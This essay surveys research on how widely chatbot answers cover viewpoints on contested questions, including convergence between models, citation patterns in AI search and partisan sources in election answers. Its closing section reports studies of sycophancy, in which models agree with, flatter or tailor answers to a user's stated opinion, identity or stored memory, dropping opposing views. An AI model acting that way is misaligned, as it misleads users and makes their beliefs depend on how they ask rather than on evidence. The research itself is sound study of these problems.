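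These percentages describe how equally a model treats the two sides, so they can be high even if both responses are narrow. A model that argues only A when asked to support the congestion charge, and only C when asked to oppose it, could be perfectly even-handed even though each response has a viewpoint coverage of 20%. The separate measure of counterarguments would detect some of this narrowness, but a response can acknowledge one objection and still omit the rest. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it.

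Anthropic has continued to cover political even-handedness in its later system cards, the reports it publishes on its tests of new models. One card that covers election integrity also has a section on "political bias and even-handedness". In the card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the two models perform much like their predecessors on prompts about bias and integrity. If Anthropic still uses the November 2025 measures, this result means that the models treat opposing sides about as equally as before, but they could do so while covering fewer views on each side.

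## Do repeated answers and different models converge on the same views?

If an answer covers only two of the five viewpoints on the congestion charge, the omission matters less when the resident can find the other three by asking again or trying another chatbot. Whether they can depends on how much one model's answers vary and how much models differ from one another. Research from 2025 and 2026 seems to conflict on this. Wright and colleagues found that the claims in models' answers had become much more varied since 2022. Kim and colleagues found that when five leading models of 2026 wrote about the same debate, each model's main argument nearly always matched that of at least one other. These findings can both be right, because the researchers counted different things and compared them with different baselines.

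### Why equal samples mislead

Wright and colleagues asked 27 models about 155 topics, with 200 differently worded requests for each topic. They ran each model both on its own and with passages from web pages to draw on. This produced 1.7 million responses and 70 million claims. They then grouped the claims by meaning, a step with the errors described earlier, and calculated the effective number of claims for each model and topic.

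Comparing two models by taking the same number of claims from each can understate how much they differ in variety. Suppose model X can make 20 different claims about the congestion charge and model Y can make 200, and each model makes all of its claims equally often. A sample of 100 claims from X would include nearly all 20, while a sample of 100 from Y would include only about 79 of the 200. Y would look about four times as varied as X, although it is ten times as varied.

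The comparison is fairer if the two samples have the same sample completeness, which is the estimated share of a model's whole output distribution that a sample has captured. Here it is about 99% for X and 39% for Y. A researcher who doesn't know the full range of claims can estimate completeness from the rare ones:

completeness = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

In this formula, n is the number of claims in the sample, f₁ is the number of distinct claims that appear exactly once, and f₂ is the number that appear exactly twice. The reasoning comes from ecology. The larger the share of species a birdwatcher has seen only once, the more species they have probably missed.

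Suppose a sample has 100 claims, with 20 distinct claims that appear once and 10 that appear twice.

1. The first fraction is 20/100 = 0.20.
2. The second is (99 × 20) / (99 × 20 + 2 × 10) = 1,980/2,000 = 0.99.
3. Completeness is 1 − 0.20 × 0.99, or about 0.80.

If the researcher drew one more claim, there would be roughly a one in five chance that it was new.

The last step is downsampling, or randomly discarding claims from the more complete samples until all samples are equally complete. For X, about 10 claims reach the 39% completeness of Y's sample, and about 8 of those would be different from one another. Comparing 79 with 8 gives roughly the true ratio of ten to one. Wright and colleagues did this for every topic, using the lowest completeness that any model had reached.

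### Newer models made more varied claims than older ones

The effective number of claims rose from one generation to the next in three of the four model families, with Alibaba's Qwen as the exception. GPT-5 scored more than five times as high as GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released a year earlier. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the newest model in the study, so these results don't cover models from 2026.

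| Source of the claims | Effective number of claims per topic |
|---|---|
| Average model, without web pages | about 940 |
| Average model, with passages from web pages | about 1,600 |
| GPT-5, the highest-scoring model | 2,621 |
| Up to 40 web pages from Google | 3,110 |

Retrieval helped considerably, but not equally for every country. It helped most where the search results were themselves varied (a correlation of 0.73), and Wright and colleagues had searched from the United States. Small models scored about 219 higher than medium-sized ones, and large models about 186 lower. The researchers suggest that large models memorise more of their training text and so return to the same material. Size can't be the only factor, since GPT-5 scored highest and is unlikely to be a small model.

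The web pages scored 18.7% higher than GPT-5. Wright and colleagues consider this difference a minimum, because the sample of web pages was usually less complete than the models' samples and they could not correct for that. They also searched the web only for the name of each topic, such as "democracy", while they gave the models 200 different requests.

But a searcher doesn't read all 40 of the available web pages. Half of the pages were longer than about 2,100 tokens (words or parts of words). Forty pages of that length would be about as long as a short novel, and the average page was six times longer. Nor does any one reader see all 200 answers that were pooled for the models' score. The comparison therefore shows that a large set of pages contains more distinct claims than a large set of answers, but not that a resident who opens two of the pages learns more than one who reads a single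 answer.

More claims also don't necessarily mean more viewpoints, especially with these topics. Only 30 of the 155 were general, such as universal basic income and nuclear weapons. The rest were people and events from 12 countries, such as Nelson Mandela and the Berlin Wall, and many of the claims about them are presumably plain facts.

### Five models often made the same argument

The arguments that Kim and colleagues studied are much closer to viewpoints. They gave the question from each of the 195 *New York Times* debates to GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7. Each model wrote as many separate essays as the debate had human writers, and the researchers chose one representative main argument per model. They then counted how many of these five arguments were unique, and did the same for the human writers' arguments.

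An argument is unique if it doesn't substantially overlap with any other in its group. Larger groups offer more chances of a match, so the researchers calculated the share of unique arguments to expect in random samples of the same size. For a group of N arguments and samples of m,

U = (1/N) Σ C(N − 1 − dᵢ, m − 1) / C(N − 1, m − 1)

where dᵢ is the number of other arguments that match argument i, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Each fraction is the chance that argument i has no match in a sample that includes it.

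Suppose six residents each write an essay about the congestion charge. Two argue for A, and one each for B, C, D and E. In a random sample of five essays, any argument for B, C, D or E is unique. If an essay arguing for A is in the sample, its argument is unique only if the other A essay is the one left out, which has a 1 in 5 chance. The expected share of unique arguments is (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.2)/6, or about 73%.

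| Share of arguments that are unique | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Main arguments, *New York Times* (195 debates) | 65.3% | 3.4% |
| Main arguments, *Boston Review* (61 forums) | 78.6% | 18.4% |
| Main arguments, six most recent *Boston Review* forums | 84.0% | 35.6% |
| Supporting arguments in essays with the same main argument (16 *New York Times* debates) | 41.0% | 9.1% |

In the debate about Americans and cleanliness, all five models argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the rest, but only two of the nine human writers did. Most of the models' arguments (77%) overlapped with something a human writer had said in the same debate.

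The six recent forums are a check on whether the models were repeating debates from their training data. The gap between people and models was smaller in these forums, but it remained. The check is fairly weak because only Gemini had a published training cutoff before all six forums.

The study probably widens the gap by counting each human writer individually but each model only through its representative argument. If Claude argued for A in four essays and for E in a fifth, E would probably be dropped before the comparison. The 3.4% therefore measures how much the models' typical arguments differ, not the full range of arguments a user might get by asking repeatedly.

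The other is that editors choose contributors who will disagree. Suppose that public support for viewpoints A to E is 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If five residents were picked at random, on average about 35% of them would hold a viewpoint that nobody else in the group held. A panel with one supporter of each viewpoint would score 100%, so an editor's choices alone could nearly triple the human score. But even 35% is about ten times the models' score, so the public's views would have to be very uniform for randomly picked residents to score as low as the models. The study is strong evidence that these models' typical arguments converge, but it doesn't show how much narrower they are than ordinary people's.

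### Asking for variety recovers some of the missing arguments

Kim and colleagues also asked each model to write a set of essays at once and make them as different as possible. Each model then typically covered between 50% (Claude) and 55% (Gemini) of the distinct human arguments in a debate. Together, the five models covered 73.9% of these arguments. They covered 98.1% of those that several people had made, but only 67.8% of those that only one person had made.

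Coverage of about half of the human arguments is hard to judge without a human comparison. About two thirds of those arguments were unique within their debate, so a second panel of invited writers would probably have missed many of them too.

More varied answers didn't always cover more of the arguments people made. In these sets, 82% of Gemini's main arguments were unique, compared with 65.3% for people, but Gemini covered only slightly more of the human arguments than Claude did. A researcher who measured only variety would have concluded that Gemini was more diverse than people.

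How developers train models may be one reason for the convergence. Developers often use reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Kim and colleagues tested two reward models and four other automatic evaluators on essays from the same debates. All six tended to score essays with common arguments higher than essays with unique ones. Training a model on such scores could push it towards common arguments, though the researchers didn't test this.

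### Other open-ended tasks show a similar gap

The best-known study of repeated answers, *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), covers a much wider range of requests. It tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended queries that people had put to a chatbot, collecting 50 answers per query from each model, and focused on 25 of the models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's answers to the same query was above 0.8. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a self-help page, although models from the same company are more likely to give matching answers than models from competitors.

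Jiang and colleagues also found that the 50 most similar answers to each query came from about eight different models on average. If every model had its own style and ideas, all 50 would come from one model. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, they would come from about 22, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. The observed number is closer to what we would expect from distinct models than from interchangeable ones.

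The similarity scores have the baseline problem described earlier, and the revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* acknowledges that random pairs of answers are not a matched baseline. A human baseline is also becoming harder to obtain. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one through crowdsourcing but gave up because they suspected a language model had written most of the submissions.

Two studies from 2026 do have human baselines. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* tests five open models of modest size on three creative tasks. It counts a human response as covered if at least one model response is close to it in meaning, and compares each model's coverage with that of a second human sample of the same size.

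| Task | Models' average coverage | Coverage by other people |
|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 35% | 89% |
| Ten unrelated words | 39% | 89% |
| Harry Potter fan fiction | 47% | 89% |

The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses, and adding more models, up to all five, brought diminishing gains. But these averages include results from a setting with little randomness in word choice. With more randomness, coverage of uses for a rope rose from 21% to 50%, so part of the gap depends on a setting that developers can change.

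*Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* measures book reviews by the aspects they mention, such as the plot or the characters, and by their perspective, meaning the mix of aspects in a whole review. When a Gemini 2.5 model wrote reviews in the voices of many different people, they covered 97.9% of the aspects in human reviews but only 33.8% of the perspectives. Across all the models and prompts, coverage of perspectives ranged from 28.5% to 51.6%, compared with 97.6% for a separate set of human reviews. The exact percentages depend on the researchers' choice to sort each book's reviews into five perspectives, but the Gemini reviews still covered a much smaller share of perspectives than of aspects.

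None of the three studies focuses on contested questions. They make it more plausible that models' arguments converge, but provide little evidence about how many views on a congestion charge a user would see.

### Did the variety move inside the answer?

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) offered a more favourable explanation for why answers look alike. In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, they argued that training a model to be a helpful assistant moves the variety found across several answers into one longer answer. Suppose that before this training, a model gives five answers, of which two argue for A, one for C and one for D, and one makes no sense. After training, it might give the same answer five times, covering A, C and D each time. A similarity score would show a loss of variety, although each reader would now see three viewpoints instead of at most one.

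Lake and colleagues compared the basic version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, with its chat version. They used 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and collected five answers to each. The chat version's answers were more alike, much longer (averaging 412 words against 37), and far more likely to present both sides. Material found only in the basic version's answers was mostly unhelpful, as judged by GPT-4.

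This is evidence that similar answers aren't necessarily narrow, but the test was lenient. Even "supporters say A, critics say C" would count as presenting both sides. GPT-4 might also have marked down an unusual but serious view as unhelpful.

Later data support the idea only in part. Of Schaeffer and colleagues' 750 metaphors about time, 132 were menus that offered several metaphors at once, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. Of the 37 things the models compared time to, 26 appeared only in menus. When the researchers left the menus out, the effective number of comparisons fell from 6.23 to 1.86. In this case, most of the variety was inside individual answers.

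However, a single answer to a contested question often leaves views out, as the low coverage scores from Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest. An opinion essay also has little room for different views, because it usually defends one main argument. Someone who asks a chatbot for an essay on the congestion charge will probably get one argument, and the studies of convergence suggest that other chatbots would often make the same one.

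Wright and colleagues pooled the claims from 200 answers before measuring diversity, so their score would be the same whether each answer contained a few of the claims or nearly all of them. Their findings therefore can't settle whether the answers converge on the same views.

### How diversity can rise while models converge

The choice of unit can make a trend appear or disappear. Wright and colleagues remeasured their data with Jiang and colleagues' method, which compares the similarity of whole answers instead of counting distinct claims. The effects of retrieval and model size vanished, as did most of the improvement over time, although GPT-5 still stood out. Answers from newer models contained more distinct claims, but most still resembled one another as whole texts about as much as before.

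Each model can also become more varied while the models grow more alike. Suppose there are only two chatbots.

| | Earlier generation | Later generation |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoints from chatbot X | A, B | A, B, C |
| Viewpoints from chatbot Y | C, D | A, B, C |
| Viewpoints per chatbot | 2 | 3 |
| Viewpoints across both | 4 | 3 |

A researcher would find rising diversity by studying one chatbot at a time, as Wright and colleagues did, but convergence by comparing the chatbots with each other, as Kim and colleagues did. The resident gets more viewpoints from X than before, but no longer gains anything by also asking Y.

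Convergence between models could also matter in the long run. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) found that, in simulations with small models that repeatedly trained on their own output, several different models eventually performed better than a single one.

Whether models are growing more alike depends on the measure. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) reports that the average distance between different providers' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 over three years on a task that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) also reports a 10% fall between 2024 and 2026 when distance is measured with embeddings. But it uses 25 measures, including vocabulary, the use of lists and the way answers end. Differences between models changed significantly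 on 21 of the 25, and grew on 14 of those 21. Variety within each model changed significantly on 22, and shrank on 17 of those 22. By most of these measures, each model's own answers became more alike while different models' answers became easier to tell apart, the opposite of the pattern in the table. However, many of the measures concern form, and two chatbots can differ in vocabulary and layout while both arguing only for A.

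## Do an answer's citations show how wide a range it draws on?

Chatbots that make the same argument may cite different websites. Citations are much easier to count than viewpoints, so many studies of AI search count them. But a long list of sources shows that an answer draws on a wide range of views only if the text uses the pages it cites and those pages present different views.

### Different systems cite different websites

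In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 search queries on 11 topics to GPT-4o-mini, with and without web search, and to Google. They saved Google's ordinary results and its AI Overview, which appeared for 57.8% of the queries. Google's first page had nine or ten ordinary results, while AI Overviews cited seven sources on average and GPT-4o-mini with search typically cited three.

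The researchers then took the 100 websites that each system cited most and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of sites on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The similarity was 68% between AI Overviews and ordinary Google results, 25% between GPT-4o-mini and ordinary results, and 24% between GPT-4o-mini and AI Overviews. These percentages are lower than the share of each list that also appears on the other. Two lists of 100 with 40 sites in common have a similarity of 40/160, or 25%, and a similarity of 68% means about 81 sites in common.

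Huang and colleagues use "answer bubble" for this difference between systems, in which people get a different picture of the same question depending on which system they ask. This is closer to fragmentation than to homogenisation. It doesn't contradict the finding that leading models often make the same argument, because two models can draw the case for viewpoint A (the congestion charge cuts traffic and pollution) from entirely different websites.

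Lists pooled over thousands of queries also reveal little about any single question. *Navigating the Shift* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared sources query by query, using 1,000 requests for rankings of consumer products and services. The average Jaccard similarity with Google's top ten was 4% for GPT-4o, 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 13% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 15% for Perplexity Sonar Pro. These figures may be low partly because the answers cite fewer websites than Google lists. If Google lists ten websites and an answer cites three, the similarity can't exceed 30%, even if all three are on Google's page.

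Both studies found that GPT models cite few forums and social media sites. Huang and colleagues found that these sites made up 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's citations, 8.5% of those in AI Overviews and 13.4% of ordinary Google results. GPT-4o-mini took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopaedias and reference sites, against about 10% for both Google systems. For consumer electronics, Chen and colleagues put the share of social sites at 34% for Google, 8% for GPT-4o and 1% for Claude. This could matter for the congestion charge, because a driver who can't afford it is more likely to post on a forum than to appear in an encyclopaedia.

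### An answer can cite a source and barely use it

For each of the two systems that cite sources, Huang and colleagues analysed the answers to 1,100 queries to find out how much each source contributed.

1. GPT-4o-mini split each answer into single factual statements, about 16 per answer.
2. Software saved the text of each cited page and cut it into passages of about 100 words.
3. A smaller language model estimated the probability that each passage entails each statement.

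Averaging these probabilities gives p(q, k), a score for how strongly source k supports the answer to question q. The researchers used it in two measures. The first, equal coverage, concerns a single answer with K sources:

EC(q) = (1/K) Σ |p(q, k) − p̄(q)|

Here p̄(q) is the average score of the answer's sources. Despite the name, a higher value means the answer uses its sources less equally, and 0 means every source contributed equally.

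The second measure, coverage parity, shows whether the same type of source contributes too little in answer after answer:

CP = (1/|A|) Σ |average of p(q, k) − p̄(q) for sources of type a|, summed over all types a in A

Suppose an answer about the congestion charge cites the transport department, a newspaper and a drivers' forum, with scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The average score is 0.5, so the gaps from the average are +0.3, 0 and −0.3. Equal coverage is the average size of these gaps, 0.6/3 = 0.2. Coverage parity is calculated the same way, but after averaging each source type's gaps across answers. If a second answer has the same gaps, coverage parity is also 0.2. But if the department's and the forum's scores are swapped in the second answer, each type's gaps cancel out and coverage parity is 0, although equal coverage is still 0.2 for both answers.

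AI Overviews used their sources slightly less evenly than GPT-4o-mini did, with an average equal coverage of 0.177 against 0.164. This may only reflect the number of sources, which averaged 5.0 for AI Overviews and 2.7 for GPT-4o-mini in this part of the study. With fewer sources, each one has more influence on the average it is compared with, so the gaps are smaller. If scores varied equally in both systems, an answer with five sources would typically score about 10% higher than one with three, and the observed difference was 8%.

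The differences between source types were much larger. In AI Overviews, forum and social media pages scored 22.1 percentage points below the average of the sources cited with them. The overall average was about 45%, so these pages contributed roughly half as much as a typical source. Wikipedia scored 5.4 points above average. An AI Overview that lists a Reddit thread may therefore seem to draw on ordinary people's opinions when little of its text comes from them.

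Several things besides neglect could contribute to the forum gap. Pages of under 200 words scored 17.7 points below average in AI Overviews, and many forum pages may be short. The software may have saved a thread's opening post but missed the replies. An informal post also may not strictly entail a statement that paraphrases it. Huang and colleagues did not have people check the extracted statements or the entailment scores, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Their queries were ones that Google users had typed around 2018, mostly to look up facts. AI Overviews may treat forum posts differently on contested questions.

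An answer can also contain material that none of its sources supplied. When Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, 16% of the products and companies in its rankings appeared in none of the web passages it had retrieved. Kirsten and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o that could decide whether to search. It cited 0.4 web pages per answer, compared with 8.6 for Google's AI Overviews. Its answers still covered 71% of all the concepts that any of the tested systems brought up, compared with 78% for Google's ordinary results. An answer without citations can therefore be fairly broad.

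### Fewer outlets than Google News, but further from Google's top results

Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, compared three models with Google News. Every evening from 15 to 21 May 2025, they asked each model for the ten latest online articles on each of 24 topics, including the Gaza war, US tariffs and sea-level rise. They then counted the different outlets that appeared for each topic. (The last column below comes from dividing the links per topic by the outlets per topic.)

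| | Links collected | Outlets per topic | Links per outlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 19.8 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 15.2 | 2.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 13.1 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1,657 | 11.1 | 6.2 |

GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of narrower sourcing, because it gave almost as many links as Google News but to little more than half as many outlets. Claude also linked to significantly fewer outlets than Google News. Gemini did not, even though it gave only half as many links and so had fewer chances to include another outlet. Minici and colleagues report that adjusting for the number of links did not change their findings.

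They also used the Gini index to measure how unequally the links were spread over outlets. Only GPT-4o-mini's links were spread significantly more unequally than those of Google News. OpenAI's financial ties to publishers may be one influence. GPT-4o-mini ranked 68 outlets that have partnerships with OpenAI higher than the other systems did, and gave them a larger share of its links. This could be a deliberate preference, or OpenAI may have better access to its partners' pages.

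The researchers used ratings of outlets' political lean and reliability from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Claude and GPT-4o-mini linked to more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, and Gemini to slightly more left-leaning ones. These differences are relative to Google News, which gave more prominence to The New York Times and The Guardian, so they don't show that any model leaned right overall. GPT-4o-mini's outlets had higher reliability ratings than those in Google News, Claude's had slightly lower ones and Gemini's were about the same. But when the researchers used ratings by Wikipedia's editors instead, all three models' outlets, including Claude's, were rated more reliable than those in Google News.

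Kirsten and colleagues ran 4,606 queries on politics, science, products and general knowledge through Google web search and generative search systems from Google and OpenAI in the summer of 2025. They concluded that most of the generative systems "cover a wider range of sources" than web search. On average, 53% of the websites cited in Google's AI Overviews were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing even from the top 100.

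The two teams meant different things by range. Suppose Google lists ten websites about the congestion charge and a chatbot cites four, three of which aren't on Google's page. The chatbot has the wider range by Kirsten and colleagues' method, because 75% of its sources are outside Google's top results, but the narrower range by Minici and colleagues' method, because it cites fewer sources. None of the four generative systems that Kirsten and colleagues first tested cited more pages per answer than Google's usual ten. AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash cited about 8.5, and a version of GPT-4o that always searches cited 4.1.

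The two studies also used different tasks and baselines. Minici and colleagues asked for lists of recent articles and pooled a week of results, which favours a service like Google News that carries new stories from many publishers every day. Kirsten and colleagues asked ordinary questions and compared the sources with Google's general search results, which may change little in a week.

It also matters whether researchers test a model through a developer's interface or through the product that people use. For *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) typed 712 queries on politics, health and the environment into the public websites of four chatbots. ChatGPT cited about 15 sources per response, nearly twice as many as Copilot, Perplexity or Gemini, and it cited the most websites overall (3,964). But its citations were also the most unevenly distributed across websites, with a Gini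 index of 0.65, compared with 0.49 for Copilot. A system can therefore cite more websites than its competitors and still rely more heavily on a few of them.

More distant sources did not bring in more content either. In the revised version of their paper, Kirsten and colleagues report that Gemini's answers covered 78% of concepts, the same as the first page of ordinary Google results. On the queries where the systems differed most, many of which were vague or ambiguous, ordinary results covered 67%, AI Overviews 55% and GPT-4o with optional search 48%.

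On the yes-or-no questions that the researchers used to test how often answers change, Google's top ten results all agreed only 16% of the time, while 74% of the generative answers gave a plain yes or no. This suggests that disagreement between pages often disappears when a system writes a single answer. The 16% is probably too low, though, because a language model labeled every result. If it mislabeled one result in ten, ten results that all agreed would appear unanimous only about 35% of the time. Some of the questions were also purely factual, such as whether two Spanish provinces share a border, and showing more disagreement on those wouldn't help the reader.

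### Partisan and AI-written sources on elections

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, several organisations checked which sources chatbots cited. One of them, NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news sites, gave seven chatbots 24 election prompts each. The prompts involved 12 partisan websites that look like local news, six on each political side. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a site as partisan. ChatGPT cited them in 17 of its 24 answers and Grok in 7.

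Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard pointed out that the left-leaning networks had published far more often, so the imbalance may reflect what was available to the chatbots more than any political slant in the chatbots themselves. Because the prompts were connected to the 12 sites, the combined 48.2% is not an estimate of how often such sites appear in election answers generally.

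*Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes a similar network that NPR found. When a reporter asked which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Beacon had published 16 stories, all about McCann. It is one of 37 linked sites, whose operators NPR could not identify. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 responses, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026). Huo reported that Google's products did not promote the sites.

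A single person can have a similar effect. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, quotes The Washington Post's tests of the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence chatbots. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on voter guides from established nonprofits, but in a second round of tests it often linked to the Ballot Brief too. If competing chatbots use the same obscure site, comparing their answers is a weaker check.

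Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, flagged about 16% of the 19,154 cited pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos tested. Copilot spread its citations most evenly but had the highest share of flagged pages, at 27.8%, compared with 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. The true share of AI-written pages may be higher, since Pangram missed about 31% of articles from news sites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. Such pages aren't necessarily wrong, but if language models tend to make the same arguments, five AI-written pages may well contain fewer viewpoints than five pages by different people.

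Most of these audits didn't compare chatbots with a search engine, so they can't show that chatbots are worse than the search engines they replace. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), a test with NewsGuard, did make that comparison. It found that AI answers and search results cited state-controlled and state-aligned media at largely similar rates, and that AI answers were less likely to repeat false claims or leave them unchallenged.

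For some election questions, such as when the polls close, a voter needs a narrow choice of sources, because one official page is better than ten websites with different answers. States United's *AI and Elections* examined nearly 1,000 AI responses about voting in six states, from the fall of 2025 and the following winter. The responses directed voters to their state's official election website less than half the time.

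### Can outlets stand in for viewpoints?

Minici and colleagues treat a smaller number of outlets as a sign that people may meet fewer viewpoints, reasoning that each outlet typically has a distinct editorial perspective. This is reasonable for national newspapers with their own reporters and columnists, but less so for the mixture of pages that chatbots cite, where counting outlets can overstate or understate the range of viewpoints.

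Many outlets can publish the same text. Suppose an answer about the congestion charge cites ten news sites, six of which reprint the same agency report on traffic figures. The answer cites ten outlets but only five distinct texts, and the effective number of texts is 3.4. Such duplication may be common, since The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* describes chatbots citing syndicated or AI-summarised copies of articles rather than the originals. A researcher can merge the copies before counting, but the five remaining texts might still all argue for A.

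Conversely, if an answer cited columns from one city newspaper for each of viewpoints A to E, its sources would cover all five but count as only one outlet.

Ratings of an outlet's political lean don't solve this problem. Two left-leaning newspapers could disagree about the charge, one supporting it because it cuts pollution (A) and the other opposing it because it burdens poorer drivers (C). A left-leaning and a right-leaning newspaper could also both oppose it.

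Common ownership is harder to detect than copied text. Bot Mutiny reports that the fake local news sites promoted ten candidates, and that each candidate was also the only subject of a second site with opinion articles. An answer that cited both sites would appear to combine a news report with an independent opinion, although both sites promote the same candidate.

Unlabelled partisan sources can even improve an answer's score. Suppose a shopkeepers' association runs a website called City Traffic News, and a chatbot cites it for the statement that the charge would hurt shops. The citation adds an outlet and viewpoint D, so both the outlet count and viewpoint coverage rise. But the reader mistakes the association's argument for a reporter's finding, and is unlikely to find out, because few people open the pages an answer cites. A researcher would have to record who publishes each source and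 whether the answer identifies the publisher, as well as which viewpoints are present.

Outlet counts are still useful for studying which publishers get attention and how much power a few websites have. To study viewpoints, a researcher could adapt Huang and colleagues' approach by tracing arguments, instead of facts, from the cited pages to the answer. If a debate has five arguments, and the cited pages contain four of them but the answer contains only two, the sources cover 80% of the debate and the answer covers 40%.

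## Do answers bend towards the user's own views, and do they change what users think?

In most of the tests described so far, the question included nothing about who was asking. Real users reveal more about themselves. If a shopkeeper asks a chatbot about the congestion charge, the answer could narrow towards viewpoint D (it hurts shops) in three ways.

- Through a leading question, such as "How much trade will shops lose because of the charge?"
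- Through a stated belief or identity, if the shopkeeper first writes, "I own a shop and I think this is a bad idea."
- Through stored memory, if the shopkeeper asks only the plain question but the chatbot saved a note about the shop months ago.

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes sycophancy as a model agreeing with and flattering users, even when this makes its answers less correct. It uses "social sycophancy" for a broader tendency to protect a user's self-image. Contested questions usually have no correct answer to check against, so the best sign of sycophancy is an answer that changes when only the user's view changes.

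A narrow reply to a leading question isn't necessarily sycophantic, since the shopkeeper did ask about lost trade. But *VAL-Bench* (2025) warns that if a model's position changes with how a question is framed, users' beliefs will come to depend on how they ask rather than on the evidence.

### Stating a belief narrows the answer, but not in every model

In an early study, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave 333 opinions adapted from tweets to five chatbots, including GPT-3.5 and two small models that were already old. On average, the chatbots agreed about three times as often as they disagreed, with ratios from 1.63 to 6.22. These ratios overstate sycophancy because 199 of the opinions favoured the cause in question, such as feminism or action on climate change, and only 134 opposed it. A chatbot that supported every cause, whatever the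 user thought, would have agreed about 1.5 times as often as it disagreed, which is close to the lowest ratio.

PluralEval, the test based on Reddit discussions, avoids this problem by comparing a model's output with and without a stated belief. Mundada and colleagues found that viewpoint coverage fell systematically once the user revealed a belief, because the models left out opposing views. They told the reviewer who objected to pooled answers that they had asked for a list of possible opinions in a single request. This makes the fall more striking, because the user had asked for a range of views. A stated belief also made GPT-4.1 worse at judging which of two opinions was more popular, lowering its accuracy by about six percentage points, to 71.2%.

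A user's opinions and political identity can have separate effects on a model's answers. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, asked 13 models to comment on 450 short news items about US policy, each with evidence for both sides. The prompts included a user's opinion, a description of the user's political type (such as "Committed Conservatives"), both or neither. Three LLM judges checked the comments for bias.

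| What the model knew about the user | Comments that omitted one side's facts or arguments | Comments that treated one position as the only defensible one |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9% | 18% |
| Identity | 20% | 30% |
| Opinion | 28% | 38% |
| Both | 39% | 49% |

The first column approximately measures lost viewpoints, and roughly doubles or triples when the model has one piece of information about the user. The prompts probably encouraged some of this, because they requested an opinion and introduced the identity as the background of the person the analysis was for. The judges' stance scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (r = 0.63 on 100 comments).

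The models varied widely around these averages. On a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right), Llama 3.3-70B's comments were 10.3 points apart depending on whether the user had given a right-wing or a left-wing opinion, while Qwen3-32B's were only 1.1 points apart. Kimi K2.5 moved away from the user's opinion by 5.2 points but was the model most affected by the user's identity, with a gap of 15.8 points. A test that used only stated opinions would have missed its sycophancy. Across the 13 models, those that responded more to opinions tended to respond less to identities (rank correlation of −0.76).

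Even a plain question may carry such cues. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares the problem to interviewer effects in surveys, where people answer differently depending on who seems to be asking. If a model infers that a standard political questionnaire comes from a researcher, its answers may be partly tailored to what a researcher would be likely to want.

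Theory doesn't clearly predict an echo chamber. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) uses a mathematical model and concludes that an AI's advice is less distorted when a person's preferences and prior beliefs coincide. In this model, the shopkeeper who dislikes the charge and expects it to fail would get less distorted advice than one who dislikes it but suspects that it works.

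### Memory changes which sources an answer cites

When a model has memory, users can influence its answers without intending to. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models with two weeks of context from 38 real users. Memory profiles caused the largest increases in overly agreeable replies, such as a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the models reflected a user's viewpoint more only if they could accurately infer it from earlier conversations. Some models also became more agreeable when the context was synthetic, so not every increase in agreement is due to personalisation.

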